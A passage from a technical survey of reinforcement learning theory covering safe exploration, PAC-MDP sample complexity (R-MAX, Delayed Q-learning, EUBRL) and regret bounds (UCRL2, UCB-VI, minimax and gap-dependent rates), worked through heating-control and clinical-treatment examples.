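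The agent can no longer use earlier gains to offset the losses from an experiment, so the StepMix algorithm blends the default with a more exploratory policy. At each decision, it follows one or the other with a given probability. It uses a blend only if a pessimistic estimate of the blend's value is above the minimum, and it can explore more as its estimates improve.

The stricter condition costs surprisingly little. Let κ be the loss per episode that the designer tolerates and Δ_b the default's own shortfall against an optimal policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the price added to the usual regret bound is of the order of

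- H³SAΔ_b / (κ(κ + Δ_b)) for the best algorithm under the cumulative condition,
- H³SAΔ_b / κ² for StepMix.

With κ = 0.7 and Δ_b = 2, the second quantity is about four times the first, and neither grows in proportion to the number of episodes. But the ratio becomes large if the designer tolerates very little loss.

Li, Huang and colleagues argue that a condition on every episode could ensure that a robot is not damaged while it learns to walk. But their condition constrains only the expected return, so it doesn't guarantee this. For example, if each patient receives a single treatment and α = 0.1, a policy that gives an untested drug with probability 0.1 and the default otherwise meets the condition even if the drug never works. About one patient in ten would then receive a useless drug.

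*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every chosen action to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the default's. The agent can still learn about new actions because rewards in this setting depend linearly on known features, so the results of one action are evidence about similar ones.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) sets α to zero. Its algorithm for search engines learns a new policy from records of the current one. The algorithm deploys the new policy only when the lowest plausible estimate of the new policy's performance is at least as high as the highest plausible estimate for the current one. The proof limits the chance of a wrong deployment at any given time to 2δ, or 10% in the paper's experiments, but it doesn't limit the chance of at least one wrong deployment over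 a whole run.

### Harm to individuals

All the conditions so far compare averages, and a treatment that is better on average can still be worse for many people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on each occasion two of the four patients do worse than they would have with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the rate of harm from 1/2 to 1/4.

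They define the *harm rate* of an action a, compared with an alternative a′ for patients in state x, as

Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) is the outcome that a patient would have under a. The *harm value* is the average of max{Y(a′) − Y(a), 0}. This is again a shortfall cut off at zero, but for individual outcomes instead of the average returns of policies. The alternative can also be whatever a reference policy would have chosen.

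Harm to individual patients is difficult to measure because no one sees the outcomes of both drugs for the same patient. Suppose a new drug cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. The new drug might cure everyone the old one would have cured, and so harm nobody. Or the 40% it doesn't cure might all have recovered on the old drug. Both cases fit the same cure rates, so even a very large randomised trial of the two drugs could not distinguish a harm rate of 0 from one of 40%. The new drug's shortfall against the old is −0.1 in both cases.

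Li, Wu and Shi deal with this by assuming how strongly a patient's two possible outcomes are correlated. Since the correlation can't be determined from the data, they recommend repeating the analysis with a range of values. Their method reduces each reward by a penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate, then learns a policy from existing records.

In a test on simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, a policy trained only for good outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 27%. With a moderate penalty and an assumed correlation of zero, the score fell by 16% to 5.11 and the harm rate fell to 8%. At a correlation of 0.5, the same penalty gave a score of 5.09 and a harm rate of 11%. The treatment in the records did worse on both measures, with a score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

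## What does sample complexity count in PAC-MDP theory?

Many agents run without episodes that could be sorted into good and bad, so theorists count time steps instead. Suppose a program controls the heating in a building. Every minute it measures which of ten temperature bands the building is in and sets the heating to off, low or high. The reward is 1 for a comfortable minute and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

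### Counting the steps with a poor policy

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this count and named it the *sample complexity of exploration*. As Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, state it, it is the number of time steps t at which

V^(A_t)(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where s_t is the state at time t, V* is the value of an optimal policy, and A_t is the agent's policy at that time. In other words, a step counts as a mistake if the agent's shortfall from its current state exceeds ε.

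The policy A_t includes whatever the agent would do later in response to what it observes, so its value takes future learning into account. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Ji, 2020) uses a simpler version, in which π_t is the policy the agent would follow if it stopped learning at time t.

In both versions, whether a step counts depends on the agent's policy, not just on the action it takes at that step. Suppose the building is warm and the agent's current setting is fine, but its policy is to turn the heating off as soon as the temperature drops. That minute can count even though the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong. One could instead count only the steps at which the chosen action would lose more than ε in value even if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity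 bounds*, note that any bound on Kakade's count also bounds this alternative.

The comparison always starts from the agent's current state. As Kakade points out, a bound on the count does not guarantee a good policy for every state, only for most of the states the agent visits. An agent in a trap may therefore make no further counted mistakes, because no policy could do better from there.

Kakade showed that the count can stay below a fixed number no matter how long the run lasts. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its count is at most a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and colleagues call the algorithm *efficient* if its memory and computation per step are polynomial too.

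### Two older models of learning

Strehl and colleagues compare this definition with two older ones from the theory of prediction. The more similar one is the *mistake bound*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. It limits the total number of mistakes a learner makes over a sequence of predictions.

For example, suppose a spam filter starts with 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is always right. It predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, and after each email it discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the filter can make at most nine mistakes, though they could happen at any time.

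PAC-MDP guarantees have the same form, but a "mistake" is now a policy whose value is more than ε below optimal rather than a wrong prediction. An agent also cannot observe this shortfall, whereas the spam filter receives feedback on each mistake.

The name PAC comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, in which a learner learns from a set of examples and then outputs a rule that should be nearly correct. All of its mistakes belong to the learning phase. A PAC-MDP algorithm has no separate learning phase and never has to signal that it has finished learning.

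### How R-MAX explores

R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, is a standard example of a PAC-MDP algorithm. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, it works as follows:

1. For each pair of a state and an action, it counts how often it has tried that action in that state. A pair is *known* once the count reaches a number m, and *unknown* until then.
2. It builds a model of the environment. For a known pair, the model uses the average reward and the frequencies of the next states from the first m tries. For an unknown pair, it assumes the maximum reward at every step from then on, a value of 1/(1 − γ).
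3. It computes a near-optimal policy for this model and follows it.
4. Whenever a pair becomes known, it updates the model and computes a new policy.

The heating program has 30 pairs, each with an assumed value of 10 at the start. Suppose the program has learned that "high" is worth 8 when the building is cold, but it has not yet tried "off" m times in that state. The model still gives "off" a value of 10, so the program turns the heating off every time the building is that cold, until it has m results for "off" there.

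R-MAX assumes the best about whatever is unknown, an approach called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it always follows the best policy for its model, and the model assigns high values to unknown state-action pairs.

### Why R-MAX makes a limited number of mistakes

The proof shows that at every step, R-MAX either has a near-optimal policy or has a reasonable chance of soon trying an unknown state-action pair. Each pair becomes known after m tries, so R-MAX can try unknown pairs at most SA × m times in total.

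Consider the next L steps, where L is long enough that rewards after that add at most ε to the value. Let p be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair within those L steps. As long as it tries only known pairs, the model describes the environment accurately, provided that m is large enough. The agent's true value can therefore be much lower than the model's value only if p is large. And because the model is optimistic, its value is at most slightly below the optimal value V*. Strehl and colleagues combine these facts into

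V*(s_t) − V^(A_t)(s_t) ≤ 3ε + 2p/(1 − γ).

If p is less than ε(1 − γ)/2, the right side is below 4ε, so the policy is near-optimal. If p is larger, the policy may be poor, but the agent has at least an ε(1 − γ)/2 chance of trying an unknown pair within L steps.

Setting ε = 0.25 in the proof gives a tolerance of 1 for the heating program. A policy whose value is more than 1 below optimal then has at least a 1.25% chance of reaching an unknown pair in the next 37 minutes. On average, it takes at most 80 such periods, or about 2,960 minutes, to try an unknown pair once. There can be at most 30m of these tries, so the number of minutes with a poor policy is also limited.

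The size of the bound follows from multiplying four quantities. There are SA pairs. Each needs m tries, where m is of the order of S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), and the factor S arises because the agent has to estimate the probability of each possible next state. Each try takes up to about 1/(ε(1 − γ)) periods, and each period lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the product is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

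*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies this argument to tasks in which the reward depends on earlier events. Its algorithm, QR-Max, separately learns how the environment behaves and how past events affect the reward. Each part has its own limit on tries, and the proof adds the two limits.

### Learning without a model

Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl and others introduced in 2006, has a PAC-MDP guarantee without estimating transition probabilities. For each state-action pair, it stores a single estimate of the value of taking the action in that state and acting well afterwards. All estimates start at the maximum possible value. After m tries of a pair, the algorithm averages the results and lowers the estimate only if the drop would be large enough.

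An estimate can't fall below zero, so it can drop only a limited number of times. These drops have the same role in the proof as newly known pairs in R-MAX. Whenever the policy is poor, the agent has a reasonable chance of soon reaching a pair whose estimate is much too high, and enough tries of such a pair will lower it. The resulting bound is

SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸).

In 2009 neither the Delayed Q-learning bound nor the R-MAX bound was better in every case. The Delayed Q-learning bound grows more slowly with the number of states, because the algorithm needs only SA accurate estimates, whereas the model in R-MAX has S²A probabilities. The R-MAX bound grows more slowly as ε shrinks and as the effective horizon lengthens.

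Szita and Szepesvári found this odd, since a model should help an agent use its experience efficiently. They changed R-MAX to use smaller batches of data and to keep collecting new batches for state-action pairs already marked as known. The bound for their algorithm, MoRmax, is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶), so a model-based algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S.

### What no algorithm can beat

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. For any algorithm there is an MDP on which, with probability at least δ, the count is at least of the order of

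SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ).

An earlier lower bound by Strehl and colleagues did not include the effective horizon, and its proof covered only algorithms of a restricted kind.

Lattimore and Hutter's difficult MDP has a waiting state, a choice state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Once the agent reaches the good or bad state, it stays there for a long time. In the choice state, one action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + 16ε(1 − γ), which is 0.58 if γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5. Every other action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability.

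Finding the better action is like finding a slightly biased coin among fair ones. If we halve ε, the probability falls to 0.54 and detecting the bias takes about four times as many trials, which is why the bound contains ε². Two of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ) arise for the same reason, since the bias also shrinks as the effective horizon grows.

The third factor comes from the waiting state, where the agent spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps before each choice. Its actions there have no effect, but the steps still count as mistakes if its policy is to choose wrongly afterwards. With γ = 0.99, one wrong choice can therefore add about 100 steps to the count.

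Lattimore and Hutter also found an algorithm whose sample complexity matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, if each action can lead to at most two next states. A building would meet this condition if its temperature each minute either stayed in its band or moved to one particular neighbouring band. In the published version of the paper, the upper bound grows with the number of transitions that have nonzero probability, so it is close to the lower bound when each action has only a few possible next states.

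### The position in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues removed the restriction on next states in 2020, but only for very small ε. Their algorithm matches the lower bound when ε is below an unspecified polynomial in 1/S, 1/A and 1 − γ. For larger ε they offer a simpler algorithm with a bound of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)^5.5).

In 2025, Ma and Lee proved that the count for their algorithm EUBRL is at most of the order of

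SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A / (ε(1 − γ)²).

The first term is the lower bound, and it is the larger of the two when ε is less than 1/(S(1 − γ)). They describe EUBRL as the first algorithm to come this close to the lower bound without a simulator. Zhang and colleagues had already reached the same rate for small enough ε, so the advance is better described as a simple, explicit condition on ε. Above that threshold, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

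EUBRL replaces R-MAX's sharp division into known and unknown pairs with a gradual one. For each pair, it plans with a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty gets most of the weight at first, and the estimated reward gets more as data accumulate. In the simplest version that Ma and Lee analyse, the uncertainty after 100 tries is a tenth of what it was after one. Many optimistic algorithms instead add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee argue that this bonus can mislead the agent while the estimate is still unreliable.

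The table applies the bounds to the heating program, with S = 10, A = 3 and γ = 0.9. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Bound on the count | Minutes at ε = 1 | Minutes at ε = 0.5 | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 3 billion | 48 billion | × 16 |
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 300 million | 2.4 billion | × 8 |
| MoRmax | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 30 million | 120 million | × 4 |
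| EUBRL | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²) | 60,000 | 180,000 | × 3 |
| Lower bound | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 30,000 | 120,000 | × 4 |

For EUBRL, halving ε multiplies the first term by four and the second by two. Their sum grows by a factor of three here, and that factor approaches four as ε shrinks.

At ε = 1, the R-MAX bound allows about 570 years of poor heating, and the EUBRL bound allows about six weeks. Most of this difference comes from better proofs and algorithms rather than a change in the problem. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds like theirs can be far too pessimistic in practice. They also note that the R-MAX bound loses a factor of S if each action has only a few possible next states, which is probably true of heating. The lower bound applies to the hardest MDP of a given size, and a real building may be much easier to learn.

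### When "PAC" means finding a good policy

Many newer papers use "PAC" for a different quantity, *identification sample complexity*. In a typical definition, from *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this is the amount of experience a learner needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the value of the best policy in a given class. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the algorithm determines when to stop and recommend a policy.

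The guarantee that Steier recommends for clinical trials is also of this kind. The best possible rate he reports for tasks with episodes is

SAH³ / ε² episodes,

up to logarithms. This is the number of episodes the learner needs before it can output a near-optimal policy, not the number of bad episodes. For the blood pressure program with ten states, three drugs and twelve weeks, it comes to 51,840 patients at ε = 1 and 207,360 at ε = 0.5.

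Zhang and colleagues cite a best rate of SAH²/ε² for the bad-episode count. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Steier's allows the transition probabilities to differ from week to week, which leaves H times as many to learn. A limit on bad episodes also does not give a limit on bad steps because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an episode can be near-optimal overall and still contain steps at which the policy is poor.

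The two notions are also easy to confuse when their formulas are identical. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) studied learning with a simulator that returns a result for any state and action on request. They proved that SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the value of every action to within ε. Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound has the same formula, but they count steps on which a running agent has a poor policy, while Azar and colleagues count simulated tries, which do no harm.

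The term "PAC-MDP" is ambiguous. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a PAC-MDP algorithm as one that finds an ε-optimal policy in polynomial time. This definition has some precedent in E³, a forerunner of R-MAX. According to Strehl and colleagues, in discounted problems E³ had to stop after polynomial time and output a near-optimal policy for the state it was in.

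In a simple bandit problem, a limit on mistakes gives us a way to identify the good arm. Suppose only one arm is good and, with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm chooses wrongly at most 100 times. If we run it for 201 rounds, then with the same probability it chooses the good arm at least 101 times, so the arm it chose most often is the good one. Strehl and colleagues use this method in the proof of their lower bound. It is harder to apply in an MDP, where the agent may rarely visit some states and so never show a good action for them.

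Both notions become less useful when the number of states is very large. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case lower bound for identification that holds even with a simulator. The bound is on the order of 1/ε² times the smallest of the number of state-action pairs, the number of candidate policies, and A^H. If the blood pressure program stored each patient's full history as its state, the first two numbers could be very large, and the third would be 3¹² = 531,441.

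### What the count leaves out

The main limitation of the definition, as Strehl and colleagues state, is that it does not restrict when the algorithm acts poorly or how poorly it acts. A bad-episode count has the same limitation. A limit of 60,000 poor minutes would allow the heating program to leave the building freezing for all 60,000.

The mistakes can also come very late. Suppose R-MAX has run the heating well for five years, and then an unusual cold spell takes the building into a temperature band it has never reached. All three settings are unknown there, so R-MAX starts to experiment. The guarantee allows this because these minutes still fall within the total. Years of good performance therefore don't show that R-MAX will make no more mistakes.

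Sample complexity also excludes losses below the tolerance ε, as it does with episodes. If ε = 1, a heating policy whose value is always 0.5 below optimal makes no mistakes that count, but with γ = 0.9 it loses 0.05 comfortable minutes every minute, or 50,000 over a million minutes.

R-MAX can get stuck in this way because it uses only the first m results for each pair. Once it has m results for every pair, its policy never changes again. The designer can reduce the permanent loss by choosing a smaller ε, but R-MAX must then try each pair more times, and halving ε multiplies its bound on the number of mistakes by eight.

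## What does a regret guarantee promise, and how is it proved?

Unlike the PAC-MDP guarantee of R-MAX, a regret bound limits the sum of all losses, however small. Jaksch and colleagues proved a typical one for their algorithm UCRL2, which learns in a single run without episodes:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)) for every starting state and every T > 1.

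Here D measures how long the agent may need to get from one state to another.

### How to read a regret theorem

The meaning of a regret guarantee depends on its reference policy, the environments it covers, the times at which it holds and how it accounts for chance.

Jaksch and colleagues compare UCRL2 with a policy that has the highest possible long-run average reward per step, written ρ*. They define regret after T steps as T·ρ* minus the total reward the agent received. Good luck therefore lowers the regret and can make it negative in a short run.

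The theorem covers every MDP with S states, A actions and a finite D whose transition probabilities and average rewards stay fixed. The algorithm needs to know S and A but not D. If the environment goes through ℓ different versions during the run, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 on a schedule, and the bound grows with ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) instead of √T.

The UCRL2 bound holds at every time T. Other theorems apply to runs whose length is fixed in advance, and the algorithm may need that length as an input. A designer who doesn't know the length can use the *doubling trick*: run the algorithm for 1,000 steps, restart it from scratch for 2,000, then for 4,000, and so on. If the original bound is proportional to √T, the trick makes the bound at most about 3.4 times as large.

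Theorists treat chance in four main ways:

- A bound in expectation limits the average regret over many runs in the same environment.
- A bound with probability 1 − δ at one time limits the regret after, say, 500 episodes in all but a fraction δ of runs.
- A bound with probability 1 − δ at all times means that, in all but a fraction δ of runs, the regret never exceeds the limit at any point.
- A bound on *Bayesian regret* limits the average over environments as well as runs, with each environment weighted by a prior probability.

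The UCRL2 theorem's guarantee covers all times at once, which is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each time. If a 95% guarantee holds separately after each of 500 episodes, a different 5% of runs could exceed the limit each time, so every run might exceed it at some point.

A bound that holds for every environment in a class also holds on average under any prior over that class, but a bound on the average may not hold for every environment. Berry's figures for clinical trials, for example, are averages over a prior, and the best strategy may lose more than the average for a particular pair of cure rates.

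*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a high-probability bound into one in expectation, which is to assume that any run in which the guarantee fails loses the maximum possible reward, HK. This adds at most δHK to the expected regret. For the blood pressure program with 500 patients and δ = 0.05, that is 300 good weeks. Setting δ to 1/500 reduces it to 12, and the main bound rises only slightly because it depends on δ only logarithmically. Converting a bound in expectation into a high-probability bound gives a weaker guarantee. If all we know is that the expected regret is at most 100, we can only conclude that at most 5% of runs have a regret above 2,000.

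A regret bound can hold for the worst environment in a class and for nearly every run. Steier calls regret an "average-case metric", which is true in the sense that it adds good and bad episodes into one total.

### How optimism limits regret

UCRL2 and many later algorithms are optimistic, like R-MAX, but their bonus for uncertainty shrinks gradually with each try. The proof is easiest to follow in tasks with episodes. The version below, for the 2017 algorithm UCB-VI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"), is simpler than the full proof that Chen and colleagues give, and its result is slightly weaker.

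The blood pressure program has ten states, three drugs and twelve weeks. Like Chen and colleagues, we assume the program is given the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities, which may differ from week to week.

The proof starts with confidence intervals. For a given state, drug and week, let P be the true probabilities of the next state and P̂ the frequencies observed in n tries. Let V* be the optimal value of each state from the following week on. To choose a drug well, the program needs PV*, the average of V* under the true probabilities, but its data only give it averages under P̂. Because V* lies between 0 and H, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that

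|P̂V* − PV*| ≤ b, where b = H·√(ℓ/n) and ℓ = ½·log(2SAHK/δ).

With this choice of ℓ, the statement holds for all states, drugs, weeks and numbers of tries at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 patients, that is 180,000 intervals. With δ = 0.05, each is only about twice as wide as a single 95% interval, because of the logarithm in ℓ.

Next, the program calculates optimistic values, working backwards from the last week. Let Ṽ be the optimistic value of each state in the following week. The optimistic value of giving a drug is

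Q̃ = r + P̂Ṽ + b,

or H if that is smaller, where r is this week's reward. The optimistic value of the patient's current state is the highest Q̃ among the three drugs.

These values are never below the optimal ones. After the last week, both are zero. If Ṽ ≥ V* for the following week, then

r + P̂Ṽ + b ≥ r + P̂V* + b ≥ r + PV*.

The right side is the true value of giving the drug and acting optimally afterwards. So the optimistic value is also high enough this week, and the same argument applies to each earlier week, back to week 1.

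We can now limit the shortfall. In episode k, the program follows the policy π_k that always picks the drug with the highest Q̃. Since Ṽ is at least V*,

Δ_k = V*(s₁) − V^(π_k)(s₁) ≤ Ṽ(s₁) − V^(π_k)(s₁).

The first term on the right is the program's prediction for π_k, and the second is what patients get from π_k on average. They differ only because of the bonuses and the errors in P̂. Each week the bonus contributes b, and the error contributes at most another b plus a smaller term. The shortfall is therefore at most about the sum of 2b over the twelve weeks. A policy can have a large shortfall only if it leads to drugs and states with few tries, and using the policy adds to those tries.

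Finally, we add up the bonuses over all patients. A bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

A combination of state, drug and week that the program tries N times therefore contributes at most 4H√(ℓN) to the regret. There are SAH combinations and KH tries in total. The sum is largest when each combination gets K/(SA) tries, which gives

SAH × 4H·√(ℓK/(SA)) = 4H²·√(SAKℓ).

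Apart from the logarithm and some smaller terms, the regret grows with √K, so the average shortfall tends to zero.

The factor H² is larger than necessary, because the bonus allows for next week's value to vary across its full range every week. Chen and colleagues use a bonus based on the estimated variance. The weekly variances in an episode add up to at most H², the largest possible order for the variance of the whole return, and not to H times that amount. This saves a factor of √H, and the bound becomes

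Õ(√(SAH³K) + S²AH³).

The second part comes from the smaller error term above. Hoeffding's inequality applies to P̂V* because V* is fixed, but it doesn't apply directly to P̂Ṽ because the program calculates Ṽ from the same patients. The proof therefore has to bound the difference between Ṽ and V* separately.

### What changes when nothing resets the agent

Each new patient gives the blood pressure program a fresh start, but a heating program runs without interruption. If an experiment leaves the building cold, the loss continues until the building is warm again. Jaksch and colleagues measure the time needed for such a recovery by the *diameter*:

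D = max over states s and s′ of (the expected number of steps from s to s′ under the fastest policy).

If the slowest journey, from the coldest temperature band to the warmest, takes ten minutes on average, D = 10. If the environment contains a trap, D is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent with an optimal policy that would have kept the building warm throughout, so this regret includes the reward lost during recovery, which Kakade's count leaves out.

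UCRL2 learns in one continuing run without episodes, so it has no last step from which to work backwards. It picks the MDP that offers the highest long-run average reward among all those whose rewards and transition probabilities are compatible with the data so far, then follows a near-optimal policy for that MDP. It keeps this policy until it has tried some state-action pair as often under the policy as in the whole run before adopting it. If it changed policy more often, it might set off towards one promising state, turn towards another and reach neither. With this rule, the number of policy changes grows only with the logarithm of T.

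The proof again adds up the widths of confidence intervals, with D replacing H. Starting in a better state can't be worth much more than D in total reward, because the agent could get there from any other state in D steps on average. Allowing for errors in all S transition probabilities adds a factor of √S, giving a bound of order D√S × √(SAT) = DS√(AT).

Suppose the heating program has ten states, four settings and a diameter of 10, and δ = 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret after T steps cannot exceed T. The UCRL2 bound falls below T only after about 1.1 billion steps, or 2,100 years at one step a minute. Until then, the bound holds even if the program earns nothing. After 110 billion steps, it still allows regret equal to 11% of the maximum possible reward.

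Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least

0.015·√(DSAT).

The lower bound requires at least ten states and ten actions, D ≥ 20·log_A S and T ≥ DSA, so it doesn't cover the heating example. With S = A = 10, D = 20 and 100 billion steps, the lower bound is about 212,000 and the upper bound about 36 billion. The constants 34 and 0.015 account for a factor of about 2,300 in this gap, √(DS) for a factor of 14, and the logarithm for a factor of 5.

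The theorem guarantees that the agent's average loss tends to zero in every environment with a finite diameter, which is not true of a greedy agent or of R-MAX with a fixed tolerance. It also shows how the guarantee depends on the environment. For example, the bound halves if the agent can recover from any state twice as fast. However, a building manager can't use the theorem to predict how much comfort will be lost.

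Growth rates also help compare algorithms. According to Jaksch and colleagues, the older PAC bounds for R-MAX give regret of order T^(2/3) at best. When a run becomes 100 times longer, T^(2/3) grows by a factor of about 22 and √T by a factor of 10.

Later work has removed most of the gap between the two bounds. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presents a polynomial-time algorithm with regret Õ(√(sp·SAT)), where the *span* sp is the largest difference that the starting state makes to total reward under an optimal policy. The span is never larger than D. The algorithm reaches this rate only when T is at least sp¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, which is about 10⁶² steps for a span of 10, ten states and four actions. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) reduces the requirement to sp²S³A, or 400,000 steps for the same example, ignoring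 constants and logarithms.

### The best possible rate in tasks with episodes

The *minimax* regret is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst environment of a class. For tasks with episodes it is of the order of

√(SAH³K),

or HK if that is smaller. This rate is for *tabular* problems, in which the agent can keep separate estimates for every state and action. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that transition probabilities may differ between the steps of an episode, and that nothing changes from one episode to the next.

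Chen and colleagues' lower bound holds for every K if there are at least two states, three actions and two steps. Their construction resembles treating a disease that can relapse. The reward is 1 for each week the patient is healthy, and after a relapse it is 0 for the rest of the episode. Every drug has a weekly relapse risk of about 1/H, but each week one drug's risk is lower by ε₀/H². Choosing the lower-risk drug each week gives a patient on the order of ε₀ more healthy weeks.

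Relapses are rare and the drugs are very similar, so the agent needs on the order of AH³/ε₀² patients to find the better ones. If ε₀ is about √(AH³/K), K patients are too few to find them, so the agent loses about ε₀ per patient, or about √(AH³K) in total. Dividing the patients into S/2 types, each with its own best drugs, multiplies this loss by about √S.

To complete the proof, Chen and colleagues choose the better drugs at random and show that no algorithm does well on average, so every algorithm does badly for at least one choice of drugs. A lower bound on Bayesian regret is therefore also a lower bound on worst-case regret.

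UCB-VI matches this rate once K reaches about S³AH³, which is 5.2 million patients for the blood pressure program. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this requirement the *burn-in cost* and shows that an algorithm called MVP avoids it. MVP updates its estimates only when the number of tries of some combination reaches a power of two. This leaves few enough possible update histories for the proof to cover them all at once. According to Chen and colleagues, MVP is still the only algorithm known to achieve the minimax rate without a burn-in cost. They describe the same problem as open for discounted tasks and for episodes whose transition probabilities are the same at every step.

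However, MVP is optimal for every K only if we ignore logarithmic factors. Zamir and colleagues list a factor of (log K)^(5/2) in its regret bound. Even with every constant set to 1, the bound for the blood pressure program would fall below the trivial limit HK only after about 1.5 billion patients.

In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues removed the logarithms from the main term. Their algorithm has an expected regret of at most the order of

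√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)².

Its bonuses contain a logarithm that shrinks as the number of tries grows. These smaller bonuses sometimes leave the estimated value below the optimal one, so the optimism proof above no longer works. Zamir and colleagues show instead that these underestimates also add at most order √(H³SAK) to the regret. An algorithm can therefore achieve the minimax rate without always being optimistic. The improvement applies to extremely long runs, though. For the blood pressure program, the first term becomes the larger one only after about 3.6 trillion patients, ignoring constants.

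### When the best choice is clearly better

The minimax lower bound uses a different environment for each run length K, with drugs that are more alike when K is larger. In any one environment, the differences between the drugs are fixed, so a good algorithm eventually detects them. Its regret then grows only logarithmically with K.

UCB, the bandit algorithm, shows why. Let the gap Δ(a) be the difference between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm a. UCB stops choosing arm a once the arm's confidence interval is narrow compared with the gap, which takes about 8·log(T²/δ)/Δ(a)² tries. Each try loses Δ(a), so the total loss from the arm is about 8·log(T²/δ)/Δ(a). Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

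10·log(T²/δ) × (the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms),

and also at most 8·√(AT·log(T²/δ)) whatever the gaps are.

The first bound becomes very large when a gap is tiny, but each wrong choice then loses very little reward. With two arms separated by a gap Δ, the total loss over T rounds is at most the smaller of Δ·T and log(T)/Δ, up to a constant factor. For a million rounds, this smaller value is about 46 at a gap of 0.3 and 10 at a gap of 0.00001. It peaks at about 3,700, when the gap is about 0.004. This peak is √(T·log T), the rate of the worst-case bound.

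Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Their result applies to every *consistent* algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every problem of the class. This condition excludes an algorithm that always gives treatment A, which has no regret if A is better and a linear regret if it isn't. When each treatment either works or fails, the Lai–Robbins lower bound says that, for large T, the expected regret is at least about

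log T × (the sum of Δ(a)/kl(p_a, p*) over the inferior arms),

where p_a is the success rate of arm a, p* is that of the best arm, and

kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl measures how easily results can distinguish the two success rates. If treatment A cures 70% of patients and B cures 40%, kl is about 0.19. Suppose B's true cure rate were slightly above 70%. The chance that only about 40% of n patients on B would be cured is then about e^(−0.19n). A consistent algorithm has to make this chance about as small as 1/T, or it would too often abandon B when B is best. It must therefore give B to about log(T)/0.19 patients. For a million patients, that means about 72 on B and 22 lost cures. If the cure rates were 70% and 69%, about 58,000 patients would get the inferior treatment and 580 cures would be lost.

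In an MDP, the corresponding gap g is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the second-best. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCRL2 is at most 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/g plus an amount that doesn't grow with T. In the heating example with g = 0.1, the log(T) term falls below the √T bound only after roughly 100 billion steps. The gap could be far smaller than 0.1, because with ten states and four actions there are about a million policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and the best two may be almost equally good.

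A few rare situations can make the gap tiny as well. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which the available actions change between episodes, as when a drug is out of stock. They compare the agent with the best policy among the actions available that day. Their gap-dependent bound can leave out a fraction p of cases with the smallest gaps. Apart from a logarithm and a polynomial in S, A and H, it is

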